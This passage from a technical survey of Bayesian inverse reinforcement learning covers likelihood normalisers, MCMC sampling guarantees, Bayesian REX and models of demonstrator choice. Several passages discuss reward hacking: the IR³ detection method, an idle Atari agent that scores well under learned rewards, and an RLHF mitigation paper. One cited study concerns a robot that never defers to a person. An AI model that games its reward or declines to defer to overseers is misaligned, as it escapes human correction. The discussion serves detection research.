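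Averaging over the posterior hides the problem but does not remove it. With a uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1, the unnormalised posterior has a mean of 0.97 for r_R and 0.89 for r_L. An agent that maximised this mean reward would still go right, so a test that compares only policies would not detect the problem. But the destination the demonstrator avoided gets nearly the highest possible reward. The full likelihood gives means of about 0.44 for r_R and −0.44 for r_L.

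### Gaussian and Laplace priors

Ramachandran and Amir suggest Gaussian or Laplace priors for problems where most states have negligible rewards. Both priors are centred on zero, which might stop the rewards from rising to their maximum. The results below are direct calculations from the 2007 formulas, not published theorems.

Take a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ and no bounds on the rewards. Let M^π(x) be the expected discounted number of visits to state x if the agent takes each observed action and then follows policy π, added up over all k observations. Then Σ_i Q*(s_i,a_i;R) is the largest value of Σ_x M^π(x)R(x) over all policies, and the logarithm of the unnormalised posterior is, up to a constant,

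max_π [α Σ_x M^π(x)R(x) − Σ_x R(x)²/(2σ²)].

For a fixed policy, the best reward is R(x) = ασ²M^π(x). Substituting it back gives ½α²σ² Σ_x M^π(x)², so the MAP reward comes from the policy with the largest sum of squared visits. That policy must be optimal for the resulting reward, since otherwise a better one would raise the posterior. The MAP reward is therefore proportional to the discounted visits of its own optimal policy. Every policy makes k/(1−γ) discounted visits in total, so the sum of squares is largest for a policy that concentrates its visits on few states.

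For five choices of "right" with α = σ = 1, leaving out the normaliser gives MAP rewards of r_R = 36 and r_L = 9. Five more such choices would double both rewards. The avoided destination's reward, r_L, is positive because the agent lands there by accident one time in five. With the full likelihood, the MAP rewards are r_R ≈ 0.39 and r_L ≈ −0.39.

The unnormalised MAP reward can contradict the demonstration. Suppose an agent can stay or switch in each of two states, A and B, and is seen switching from A to B once, with γ = 0.9. If it then stayed at B, it would make 1 discounted visit to A and 9 to B, with a sum of squares of 82. If it went straight back to A and stayed there, the visits would be 9.1 and 0.9, with a sum of squares of 83.62. The second sum is larger, so the MAP reward is about ten times as high at A as at B, which makes the observed switch to B a mistake. The full likelihood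 depends on R(B) − R(A) and correctly favours B.

A Laplace prior behaves differently because its logarithm falls in proportion to the size of the reward. In Ramachandran and Amir's version, it falls by |R(x)|/(2σ) for each state. The unnormalised log-likelihood also scales in proportion to the reward, so doubling R doubles the difference between the log posterior at R and at zero. Zero is therefore a MAP reward unless some other reward has a higher posterior density. In that case, scaling up that reward raises the density without limit, so the posterior has no maximum and its integral is infinite, which means it isn't a probability distribution.

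In the left–right example with α = 1 and σ = 0.05, the prior subtracts 10 for each unit of r_R and each observation of "right" adds 7.2. The posterior is a proper distribution that peaks at zero after one observation, but no posterior exists after two, because the total gain of 14.4 exceeds the 10 that the prior subtracts.

This conflicts with another result in the 2007 paper. Ramachandran and Amir state, without including a proof, that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP reward under a Laplace prior when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known. That algorithm maximises the margin between the observed actions and the alternatives, but the unnormalised formula doesn't include those alternatives. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty on their size is weak, the margin in the left–right example is largest at (1, −1), while the unnormalised posterior peaks at (1,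 1).

### When zero reward fits perfectly

Dividing by only the largest term of the normaliser prevents any likelihood from exceeding 1. The likelihood of a choice becomes exp(α[Q*(s,a;R) − max_a′ Q*(s,a′;R)]), which equals 1 whenever the chosen action is optimal. Every action is optimal under a trivial reward, so all trivial rewards have a likelihood of 1. If the prior peaks at zero, the MAP reward is therefore R = 0, however much data there is.

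The same thing happens with any likelihood that asks only whether the behaviour is optimal. Choi and Kim point out that the rewards that make a policy optimal include every constant reward. Constant rewards satisfy all of Ng and Russell's linear inequalities with equality, so they lie on the boundary of the permitted region for every policy. (Inferring constraints raises a similar difficulty, since forbidding more can improve the fit.)

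Choi and Kim also show that several older IRL algorithms compute MAP rewards for suitable choices of likelihood and prior. One of their likelihoods is based on the value of the demonstrator's policy minus the value of the optimal policy. With exact values, this difference is never positive, and it equals zero at R = 0. When they pair this likelihood with a Gaussian prior to represent maximum margin planning "without the loss function", the MAP reward is zero. The loss function in the full algorithm prevents this by requiring the demonstrated behaviour to have a higher value than each alternative, by a margin that grows with how much the two behaviours differ. Zero reward gives all behaviours the same value, so it provides no positive margin.

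The full Boltzmann likelihood handles ties without an added loss term. Even as α grows without limit, it divides the probability equally among the optimal actions, so a trivial reward has a likelihood of only 1/32 for five choices between two actions. A very large α still creates a milder version of the problem, because an arbitrarily small preference for "right" then brings the likelihood close to 1, and a prior centred on zero pulls the MAP reward towards zero, but not all the way.

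Topper and colleagues use the full normaliser, but when their search over history-dependent rewards proposes one that is zero everywhere, they still discard it and draw another. Their prior gives each transition a 3/4 chance of having zero reward. They also raise the likelihood to a small power, which gives the prior more influence.

### Which papers leave it out

A paper that uses a proportionality sign may still include the normaliser. The formula P(a | s) ∝ exp(αQ*) is correct for a policy, because the action probabilities must sum to one. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) uses this form, and its algorithm then divides by the sum over actions. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* also uses it for a policy.

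The mistake is to treat exp(α Σ_i Q*) as the likelihood when comparing rewards. *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (Cui and Niekum, 2018) reprints the 2007 derivation, including the step that merges the two constants, but its own method needs the normaliser. A person labels actions as good or bad, and a bad label has probability 1 − exp(αQ*)/Z. Without Z, the probability of "right is bad" in the left–right example with rewards of 0.5 and 0 would be 1 − 36.6 = −35.6. The procedure for choosing questions therefore computes Z as a sum over actions.

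*CWAE-IRL* (Kusari, 2019) also prints the unnormalised form. Arora and Doshi's survey and *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) print only the proportional form. The formula is background in *CWAE-IRL*, which trains a neural network to infer rewards, and in *KD-BIRL*, which estimates the likelihood from earlier tasks with known rewards.

Choi and Kim had already restored the full denominator in 2011. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and Bajgar and colleagues (2024) also write it out.

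When a demonstration is a whole trajectory, there is a stronger reason to drop the normaliser, because it can take a great deal of computation. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) uses the MaxEnt likelihood with a return that is a weighted sum of features, and leaves the normaliser out of its update for the weights.

Bıyık and colleagues also restrict the weights to a ball of radius 1, so the weights can't all grow to their maximum. Under a uniform prior, the most probable weights point in the direction of the demonstrated features. If a person keeps the distance travelled down to 0.2 while raising the cup to a height of 0.9, distance gets a positive weight, even though the person may have been trying to minimise it. They use this estimate only as a starting belief and later refine it by asking people to choose between trajectories.

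### Two intractable normalisers

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, study this problem for robot arms. A person demonstrates a trajectory ξ, and the robot infers the parameters θ of the person's reward. If R(ξ,θ) is the total reward of the trajectory, the likelihood is exp(αR(ξ,θ))/Z(θ), where

Z(θ) = ∫ exp(αR(ξ′,θ)) dξ′

is an integral over every trajectory the person could have provided. (Hoegerman and Losey write β for α.)

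Statisticians call this kind of inference doubly intractable. *Scalable Bernoulli Factory MCMC for Intractable Marginalised Posteriors* (2025) explains that the term refers to two normalisers, the posterior's usual P(D) and one in the likelihood that depends on the unknown parameters. MCMC cancels only the first. In a physics example from *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Haran, Kang and Park, 2026), 300 particles can each point up or down, and the normaliser is a sum of more than 2 × 10⁹⁰ terms.

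Hoegerman and Losey group earlier approaches in robotics into those that ignore the normaliser Z, those that estimate it by averaging over random trajectories, and those that replace it with the exponential of the best trajectory's return. They list Brown and colleagues' paper among the works that may ignore Z, although the likelihood printed in that paper includes the full denominator. They support their comparison with four propositions.

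1. Ignoring Z is harmless if Z does not depend on θ.
2. If the reward is a weighted sum of features and the weights form a unit vector, Z is constant if and only if the possible feature vectors form a sphere centred on zero.
3. As α grows, the error from using the maximum instead of Z goes to zero.
4. As α grows, the maximum gives an estimate at least as accurate as the average of a finite random sample, because the sample may miss the best trajectory.

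The first proposition is correct, but the second is not quite right. Z also depends on how many trajectories lead to each feature vector, so a sphere works only if trajectories cover it suitably, for example evenly. A solid ball covered evenly also works, because rotating the weights leaves the integral unchanged. The practical conclusion still holds, because real tasks rarely have such symmetry.

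The paper's example of a robot learning how to hold a cup shows how much the choice of method matters. A person demonstrates an angle s between 0 (horizontal) and π/2 (vertical). The reward is −5(s + 1) if the person wants the cup horizontal and −(π/2 − s) if they want it vertical. Both possibilities start with equal probability. If the person holds the cup exactly horizontal and α is 1, the probability that they want it horizontal is 0.95 when Z is calculated exactly, 0.83 when Z is replaced by the largest exponentiated reward, and only 0.03 when Z is ignored.

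Ignoring Z fails here because the horizontal reward is never above −5, while the vertical reward is never below −1.57. Every angle therefore gets a higher reward under the vertical hypothesis. Hoegerman and Losey report that as α grows, a robot that ignores Z learns to hold the cup vertically, whatever the person shows it.

The cup example is also an exception to the third proposition. At s = π/12, the demonstration's reward is equally far below that of the best angle under both hypotheses. The horizontal reward falls off five times as steeply, so fewer angles come close to the best and each of them is more probable. As α grows, the exact probability of "horizontal" approaches 5/6, but the maximum method gives 1/2 for every α. The proof also assumes a single best trajectory for each θ, which excludes trivial rewards, where the maximum method does the most harm.

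In Hoegerman and Losey's tests on the cup, averaging ten random trajectories was more accurate than taking the maximum when α was 0.5, but less accurate when α was 5.

### Double Metropolis-Hastings

A fourth approach cancels Z instead of estimating it. In the exchange algorithm, which statisticians developed in the 2000s, each proposal θ′ comes with an invented trajectory ξ′ that the sampler draws from the model at θ′. With one demonstration ξ and a symmetric proposal, the sampler accepts θ′ with probability equal to the following ratio, or 1 if the ratio is larger:

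[P(θ′) exp(αR(ξ,θ′)) exp(αR(ξ′,θ))] / [P(θ) exp(αR(ξ,θ)) exp(αR(ξ′,θ′))]

Z(θ) and Z(θ′) would each appear once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so both cancel. The invented trajectory ξ′ provides the correction instead. If θ′ gives high returns to every trajectory, ξ′ also scores higher under θ′ than under θ, which offsets the demonstration's high score.

The algorithm is exact only if ξ′ is an exact draw from the model, which is usually impossible or requires too much computation. Double Metropolis-Hastings (Double MH), which Liang introduced in 2010, uses a second random walk to produce ξ′. Hoegerman and Losey applied this method to reward learning, starting the inner walk from one of the demonstrations. In the cup example, Double MH took 20% longer than averaging or maximising for the same number of steps.

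Hoegerman and Losey write that Double MH learns the reward asymptotically, but Haran and colleagues explain that the theory requires the inner and outer walks to grow long together, which is impractical. In practice, the samples therefore do not converge to the true posterior, and the usual convergence checks do not apply.

A further problem is that Hoegerman and Losey's pseudocode for K independent demonstrations draws a single trajectory and reuses it for all of them. According to *Exact and Approximate MCMC for Doubly-intractable Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025), the exchange algorithm needs one simulated observation for each real one. The normalisers still cancel when the trajectory is reused, but the Markov chain no longer has the right long-run distribution, even if the inner draw is exact.

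In the left–right example, suppose there are two equally likely candidates, the reward (0.5, 0) and the trivial reward (0, 0), and three choices of "right" with α = 1. The correct odds in favour of (0.5, 0) are 0.823 to 0.125, or 6.6. A walk with three separate draws reproduces these odds. A walk that reuses one draw always accepts a move to (0.5, 0) and accepts a move back about half the time, so its odds are 2.0, and further choices of "right" would never raise them above 2. Drawing a full set of K trajectories each time would fix this, and Hoegerman and Losey's version for demonstrations that depend on one another requires such a set.

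Their experiments nevertheless favour Double MH. A simulated robot arm pushed a box, closed a door or poured coffee, and each task had two reward features. For each task, 100 simulated people with random rewards each gave three independent demonstrations, at α = 5 and α = 25. Double MH had the smallest average error in the inferred reward parameters in every setting, and ignoring Z had the largest. For box pushing at α = 5, Double MH's error was significantly lower than that of ignoring Z (t(99) = 7.8), averaging (t(99) = 3.0) and maximising (t(99) = 3.7).

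Ten people then corrected a real robot arm's motion in three tasks. The researchers first showed each person the desired motion, so the participants knew the reward the robot was supposed to learn. Treating successive corrections as dependent on one another reduced the error. (The reported F(1,29) = 10.1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0035, not the p < .001 in the paper.) With this dependent model, Double MH had lower error than each alternative, and the motions it learned were closer to optimal under the true reward. Eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before, so the results may not apply to beginners.

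### Recent ways around the normaliser

Research since 2025 has mostly compared the demonstration with other trajectories to estimate Z or avoid computing it. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws trajectories from a separate policy and reweights them to estimate the integral. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) replaces the integral with a sum over the demonstration and K other observed trajectories. A constant reward then gives the demonstration a probability of only 1/(K+1), so other rewards can fit it better. The result depends on which trajectories are in the set, so the method also weights them by how much each should count.

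*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) infers which goal a demonstrator is pursuing. It treats the normaliser Z as a measure of the average reward that trajectories collect for a given goal, so a demonstration is good evidence for that goal only if it collects more than this average. Because Z is hard to estimate, the method trains a model to approximate the posterior over goals directly.

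*IR³* (2026) avoids the integral with an exact cancellation. It is a method for detecting reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its reward without doing what its designers intended. It assumes that the expert policy equals a baseline policy multiplied by exp(R) and divided by a normaliser. The learner sees one output from the expert and K from the baseline, all for the same prompt, and has to identify the expert's. By Bayes' rule, the probability that output i is the expert's is

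exp(R_i) / Σ_j exp(R_j),

where the sum covers only the K+1 outputs. The normaliser and the baseline probabilities appear in every term and cancel. The method needs samples from the baseline, and it can recover the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, so it can't compare outputs across prompts.

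## Which likelihoods give a posterior that is easy to sample?

Log-concave posteriors are provably easy to sample. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the posterior is log-concave under two common likelihoods, MaxEnt for whole trajectories in a deterministic environment and Bradley-Terry for a person's preferences between trajectories. The posterior is generally not log-concave under the Boltzmann likelihood, because that likelihood depends on the best plan under each reward, and the best plan switches as the reward changes.

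A feature is any measurable property of a state, such as speed or distance from a wall. Let Φ(τ) be the vector of feature totals along a trajectory τ, and w the vector of d unknown weights. The return of the trajectory is w·Φ(τ), which is linear in w.

### What log-concavity guarantees

If a density is log-concave, the points where it exceeds any given value form a convex set. A convex set has no narrow neck, so any surface that splits the probability into two large parts passes through a region of substantial probability. A random walk with a suitable step size therefore keeps crossing the surface.

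Andrieu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit convergence bounds for Metropolis Markov chains*, give a bound for one of the simplest samplers, which proposes a new point by adding Gaussian noise to the current one. They assume that the logarithm of the density curves downwards in every direction, with a curvature that stays between a positive minimum and a finite maximum. The condition number κ is the maximum divided by the minimum. If the variance of the noise is proportional to 1/d, the walk comes within ε of the target (measured by chi-squared divergence) in

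O(κd(log d + log κ + log(1/ε))) steps

from a suitable starting distribution.

A Gaussian prior supplies the minimum curvature, but a uniform prior on a box does not. *A Unified Complexity Bound for Logconcave Sampling* (Kook and Vempala, 2026) covers both cases with an algorithm that works for any log-concave density. From a warm start, it needs about d²Λ evaluations, ignoring logarithms, where Λ is the largest variance in any direction. The bound holds when the problem is scaled so that the region holding most of the probability contains a ball of radius 1. For weights between −1 and 1, Λ is at most d, so the bound is at most about d³.

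There is also a limit on how fast such sampling can be. Zhou and Suzuki (2026) prove in *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities* that some log-concave densities with κ = 2 require at least exp(c·(log d)^(1/3)) evaluations of the density and its gradient, for some constant c. This bound grows faster than any power of log d but more slowly than any power of d. Their hard cases are artificial, and a posterior over rewards may well be easier to sample.

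### Preferences between trajectories

In the Bradley-Terry model, a person compares two trajectories and prefers τ to τ′ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−αw·Δ)), where Δ = Φ(τ) − Φ(τ′).

The second derivative of log p along a direction v is −α²p(1−p)(v·Δ)², which is never positive, so log p is concave. The log-likelihood of a set of preferences is a sum of these terms, so it is also concave, and adding the logarithm of a uniform, Gaussian or Laplace prior keeps it concave.

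The same formula bounds the condition number. Since p(1−p) is at most 1/4, a Gaussian prior with standard deviation σ gives

κ ≤ 1 + ¼α²σ² Σ_i |Δ_i|².

If the features are bounded, each extra preference adds at most a fixed amount to κ. By contrast, the bound on the number of steps in the lemma behind the 2007 theorem grows exponentially with the number of observations.

With 66 preferences, 64 weights, α = σ = 1 and differences no longer than 1, κ is at most 17.5 and κd is at most 1,120. But for these values, the explicit bound that Andrieu and colleagues proved gives about 31 million steps to shrink the remaining error by a factor of e. They suspect that their constant is too pessimistic by a few orders of magnitude.

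### Whole trajectories under MaxEnt

The MaxEnt log-likelihood of a trajectory in a deterministic environment is

αw·Φ(τ) − log Σ_τ′ exp(αw·Φ(τ′)).

The first term is linear. The second derivative of the log-sum along a direction v is α² times the variance of v·Φ(τ′) over the trajectories the model generates. A variance can't be negative, so the log-sum is convex and the whole expression is concave. Among other algorithms, Choi and Kim recast MaxEnt IRL as a search for the MAP reward under a uniform prior. With linear rewards, every local maximum in that search is therefore a global one.

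Random transitions complicate the argument. One version of MaxEnt multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of its transitions. This keeps the log-likelihood concave, because the extra factors do not depend on w, but it treats the demonstrator as if it could influence luck. The maximum causal entropy model, which Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, list as a separate method, avoids that assumption. Writing V for its soft state values, the log-likelihood of a trajectory of fixed length with α = 1 and no discounting is

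w·Φ(τ) − V(s₀) + Σ_t [E V(s_t+1) − V(s_t+1)],

where E averages over the states that could have come next. V is convex in w, so the term E V can break concavity. In a deterministic environment the bracket is zero and the original proof applies.

Log-concavity limits the number of evaluations, but not the computation each one takes. In a small deterministic environment, a recursion backwards in time computes the MaxEnt sum without listing the trajectories. For n states, |A| actions and T steps, it takes about n|A|T operations, roughly as many as planning. The preference likelihood needs only the returns of the trajectories that the person compared.

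### The Boltzmann likelihood is concave in pieces

For one observed choice, the Boltzmann log-likelihood is

αQ*(s,a;R) − log Σ_a′ exp(αQ*(s,a′;R)).

This looks like the MaxEnt formula with Q* values in place of returns, but Q* is not linear in the reward because it is a maximum of linear functions.

However, the rewards that make a given policy π optimal form a convex region. Within this region, Q* equals Q^π, which is linear in the reward, so the log-likelihood is concave by the same argument as for MaxEnt.

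Where two regions meet, the best plan changes and Q* can have a kink where its slope increases. A kink in the chosen action's value bends the log-likelihood upwards, while a kink in an alternative's value bends it downwards because that value enters with a minus sign. The log-likelihood is not concave if the slope increases more for the chosen action than it does on average over all actions, weighted by their probabilities.

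The number of regions can be as high as the number of deterministic policies, |A|^n, which is 1,048,576 for four actions and ten states. Under a Gaussian prior, each region holds at most one peak, so |A|^n is also an upper limit on the number of peaks. Many regions have no peak because the density keeps rising towards a neighbouring region. Because the posterior can still have several peaks, Choi and Kim warn that a gradient search may find only a local optimum.

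### A room with two objects

The following example is a calculation from the definitions. A demonstrator stands at the door of a room that holds two objects. It can walk past, for a return of 0, or enter and take one object, for a return of r₁ or r₂. Ignoring discounting, entering is worth max(r₁, r₂), so with α = 1

P(enter) = 1 / (1 + exp(−max(r₁, r₂))).

The rewards (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both give a probability of 0.731, but their midpoint (0, 0) gives 0.5, so the likelihood is not log-concave. Each observed entry adds at least 0.38 to the near-concavity gap b, so after 100 entries the factor e^{2b} in the 2007 lemma is at least 10³³.

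Now suppose each reward has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the demonstrator enters five times out of five. The posterior has two peaks, at (1.18, 0) and (0, 1.18), because one valuable object is enough to explain the behaviour and the prior pulls the other object's reward to zero.

A ridge joins the peaks. The likelihood is the same for every pair of rewards whose larger member is 1.18, and these pairs form an L-shape with its corner at (1.18, 1.18). The prior is lower at the corner, which reduces the posterior density there to half its peak value. A walk that cuts inside the corner through (0.78, 0.78) stays at or above 63% of the peak density, so it can easily pass from one peak to the other.

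More data doesn't necessarily create a barrier. If the demonstrator enters 76% of the time over a very long record, the larger reward settles near 1.18 and the density at the corner stays at about half its peak. The ridge narrows but remains unbroken, so the walk needs smaller steps. If the demonstrator instead enters 1,000 times out of 1,000, the peaks move out to 5.2. The prior makes it very unlikely that both objects are so valuable, so even the best route between the peaks passes through a density five millionths as high as theirs, and a walk with small steps would rarely cross.

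The number of peaks is also a poor guide to mixing time. Ten separate rooms of this kind, each with its own door and five entries, produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 peaks, but the posterior is a product of ten independent two-dimensional posteriors. A sampler that changes one reward at a time therefore explores each room independently of the others, and its mixing time grows only slightly faster than the number of rooms.

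The shape of the posterior also depends on what the observer sees. If the observer sees the demonstrator take the first object on every visit, the Boltzmann posterior has a single peak. Under MaxEnt, the trajectory "enter and take the first object" has a log-concave likelihood, but the observation "enter" alone does not, because its likelihood is the sum of two trajectories' probabilities. MaxEnt gives entering a probability of 0.95 when the rewards are (3, −3) or (−3, 3), but 0.67 at their midpoint, (0, 0).

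### Bayesian Reward Extrapolation

The main use of the preference likelihood in Bayesian reward learning is Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They applied it to Atari games, where planning takes so long that ordinary Bayesian IRL is impractical. They estimate that one posterior sample would take more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor. At that rate, 100,000 samples would take over a century, whereas Bayesian REX generates that many in about five minutes on a laptop.

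The method first trains a neural network to turn game frames into 64 features. The training tasks include reconstructing the frames and predicting which of two demonstrations ranks higher, which action the player took between two frames, what comes next and how far apart in time two frames are. Brown and colleagues then freeze the features and sum them over each demonstration once. The sampler changes only the 64 weights that combine the features into a reward, so a proposal needs no planning, and computing the returns of 12 demonstrations takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications.

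Brown and colleagues ran the sampler for 200,000 steps, twice as many as in the earlier version, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*. They discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth sample after that. They ranked the 12 demonstrations by the true game score, and the likelihood covered all 66 pairs. They then trained agents on the posterior mean reward and on the MAP reward. The table compares the agents' average scores with those of T-REX, an earlier method that uses preferences to find a single best-fitting reward.

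| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | MAP reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Both rewards led to better play than the best demonstration in all five games, and the mean reward beat T-REX in three of them. But the rankings contained no human mistakes, so these results do not show how well the method works with inconsistent preferences.

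Brown and colleagues also used the posterior to look for reward hacking. In Beam Rider, an agent that does nothing survives until the emulator times out and scores zero points. This idle agent's average predicted return was 102.5, above the 57.6 of the best partially trained agent they tested. But its fifth-percentile return over the posterior was −1,557, which correctly showed that it was risky. The same check failed in Seaquest, where the idle agent had a fifth-percentile return of 842 and none of the real players exceeded 26. Adding one ranked demonstration of idling corrected the error.

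The preference likelihood is faster than the Boltzmann likelihood but uses less information. It compares only the trajectories in the data set, while the Boltzmann likelihood compares each choice with everything the demonstrator could have done instead. Brown and colleagues tested both approaches on 6 × 6 grids, where exact planning was possible. With 30 optimal demonstrations, Bayesian IRL had an average policy loss of 0.006. Bayesian REX had a loss of 0.034 with the same demonstrations, each labelled as better than random behaviour. With 30 ranked random trajectories, Bayesian REX had a loss of 0.006, while Bayesian IRL, which assumed that a competent demonstrator had produced them, had a loss of 3.158.

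### Normalised weights and the missing guarantee

Bayesian REX rescales every proposed weight vector to length 1, because the preferences alone do not fix the scale of the reward. Vectors of length 1 form a sphere, which is not a convex set, since a straight line between two of its points runs through the interior. The polynomial bounds above therefore don't apply, even though the likelihood is log-concave in the surrounding space. (The 2019 version fixed the sum of the absolute weights at 1, which has the same problem.)

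Normalising the weights to unit length can create a false peak. Suppose there are two features, α is 1, and the data consist of two preferences with Δ = (3, 1) and Δ = (−3, 1). The weights (0, 1) fit both preferences, with a likelihood of 0.53, while (0, −1) has a likelihood of 0.07. In the full disc, a walk can go from (0, −1) through the centre to (0, 1), and the likelihood rises all the way. On the circle, the walk has to go around the edge, and the likelihood first drops from 0.07 to 0.04.

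A calculation suggests that the Atari experiments avoided this problem. Differences between 12 feature vectors span at most 11 of the 64 dimensions, so the likelihood is flat in many directions. At a false peak, the likelihood would rise towards the centre of the sphere. Turning the weight vector towards a flat direction shrinks the part of it that affects the preferences, just as moving towards the centre would. The likelihood therefore rises along the sphere too, so the point is not a peak. The prior used in these experiments also requires the worst demonstration to have a non-negative return, but there are enough flat directions to satisfy that condition.

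The absence of false peaks does not prove that the sampler mixes rapidly, and Brown and colleagues list rapid mixing as an assumption. One way to guarantee it would be to sample unrestricted weights under a Gaussian prior and then rescale each sample. This would give a somewhat different posterior, because the length of w has the same effect on the likelihood as α.

### Preference posteriors since 2025

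Recent work has mostly kept the Bradley-Terry model but applied it to rewards whose posteriors are harder to sample. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) stays closest to the simple case. A robot represents the posterior over reward weights by a set of samples and asks the person to compare the two trajectories that should be most informative. Each question has its own rationality coefficient, but the likelihood remains log-concave if these coefficients are known and the reward is linear.

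Neural rewards lose this property, because the return is not linear in the network's parameters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) therefore replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian, which can be sampled without a random walk. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter linearises the preference model and updates the mean and covariance. A covariance matrix for all the parameters would be too large, so the method works in a much smaller subspace, which it finds from the early steps of ordinary training. On robot-control benchmarks, the method ran faster than four other Bayesian deep learning methods and predicted preferences at least as well. Its speed comes from the Gaussian approximation, so the results don't show how quickly a random walk would sample the exact posterior.

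Language-model research uses similar approximations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the final-layer weights as random, as Bayesian REX does, but makes the features random too, so the proof for fixed features no longer applies. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) trains a model to output a Beta distribution for the probability that one response is better than another, which avoids sampling a posterior over reward parameters.

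An approximate posterior may be enough for some decisions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) simulates a robot that learns from 30 noisy preferences and can either act or defer to a person. When the robot used a single best estimate of the person's utilities, deferring was never its best option. Two Gaussian approximations and a sampling method that needs more computation all allowed it to defer, and their decisions differed relatively little.

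## How does the assumed model of the demonstrator change the inferred reward?

Two observers of the same behaviour can reach opposite conclusions about the reward if they assume different models of choice. This can happen even with unlimited data, and even when the two models are the most common ones, Boltzmann choice over Q* and MaxEnt. A wrong value of α usually does less harm, because it may change only the scale of the inferred reward.

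### Four models of imperfect choice

The Boltzmann model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(αQ*(s,a)), while MaxEnt, in a deterministic environment, makes the probability of a whole trajectory proportional to exp(α × return).

In the maximum causal entropy model, the demonstrator maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus in each state is the entropy of its action probabilities, divided by α. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this model with α = 1. In the notation used here, with a general α, the solution is

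P(a | s) ∝ exp(αQ_soft(s,a))

Q_soft(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = (1/α) log Σ_a exp(αQ_soft(s,a))

The last line replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation. It exceeds the largest Q_soft value by at most log|A|/α, where |A| is the number of actions, so the difference approaches zero as α grows.

The fourth model assumes that the demonstrator usually chooses optimally but occasionally makes errors. In a simple version, the demonstrator picks an optimal action with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks at random from all actions. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) develops a method for handling such errors. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a hybrid model in which human raters follow the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise.

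Sparse errors matter most when a demonstrator makes a rare but serious mistake. Suppose the demonstrator in the left–right example goes right 99 times and left once, with α = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1. Without the mistake, the best-fitting difference between the rewards would be 2, the largest allowed. The mistake lowers it to 0.85 under the Boltzmann model but leaves it at 2 under the hybrid model, in which 5% of choices are wrong by chance.

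### Counting paths

The models also give different results for demonstrators who make no obvious mistakes. The next two examples are calculations from the formulas, with α = 1 and no discounting.

A demonstrator chooses between two branches. The first contains a single path and the second splits into three, and all four paths have the same return. MaxEnt gives each path a probability of 1/4, so it predicts the first branch a quarter of the time. The best paths in the two branches have the same return, so Boltzmann choice over Q* predicts the first branch half the time.

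Now suppose an observer sees an even split. For MaxEnt to fit, the single path must have a return advantage x that satisfies

e^x / (e^x + 3) = 1/2,

which gives x = log 3, or about 1.10. Under the Boltzmann model, the observer infers no advantage. If the demonstrator instead takes the first branch a quarter of the time, MaxEnt implies no preference, while the Boltzmann model implies that the second branch is better by 1.10.

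The size of this effect depends on how finely the environment divides the routes. With 30 paths in the second branch, an even split between the branches would imply an advantage of 3.40 for the single path under MaxEnt. The Boltzmann model has a similar weakness because it counts actions. If all four paths started at the first junction as separate actions, the Boltzmann model would also give each a probability of 1/4.

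MaxEnt and maximum causal entropy differ when outcomes are random. For example, a demonstrator might choose between a certain return of 0 and a gamble that returns 2 or −2 with equal probability. If MaxEnt weights each trajectory by its transition probabilities, the gamble's two trajectories have a combined weight of ½e² + ½e⁻² = 3.76, against 1 for the safe option. MaxEnt therefore predicts the gamble 79% of the time, as though the demonstrator could influence the outcome. Maximum causal entropy averages the returns before exponentiating, so it predicts each option 50% of the time.

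| Model | Probability of single-path branch | Probability of gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann over Q* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MaxEnt | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Optimal with sparse errors | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row assumes that the demonstrator breaks ties evenly.

### The same model in econometrics

Econometricians have long used the maximum causal entropy model, under the name dynamic discrete choice, to study decisions such as which job offer a worker accepts. In their version, the agent is fully rational, but each option carries a random payoff, or shock, that the agent sees but the observer doesn't. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are equivalent if the shocks are independent, have mean zero and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with scale 1. Both models then have the same soft Bellman equation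 and the same choice probabilities, so an observer who sees only states and actions can't distinguish them.

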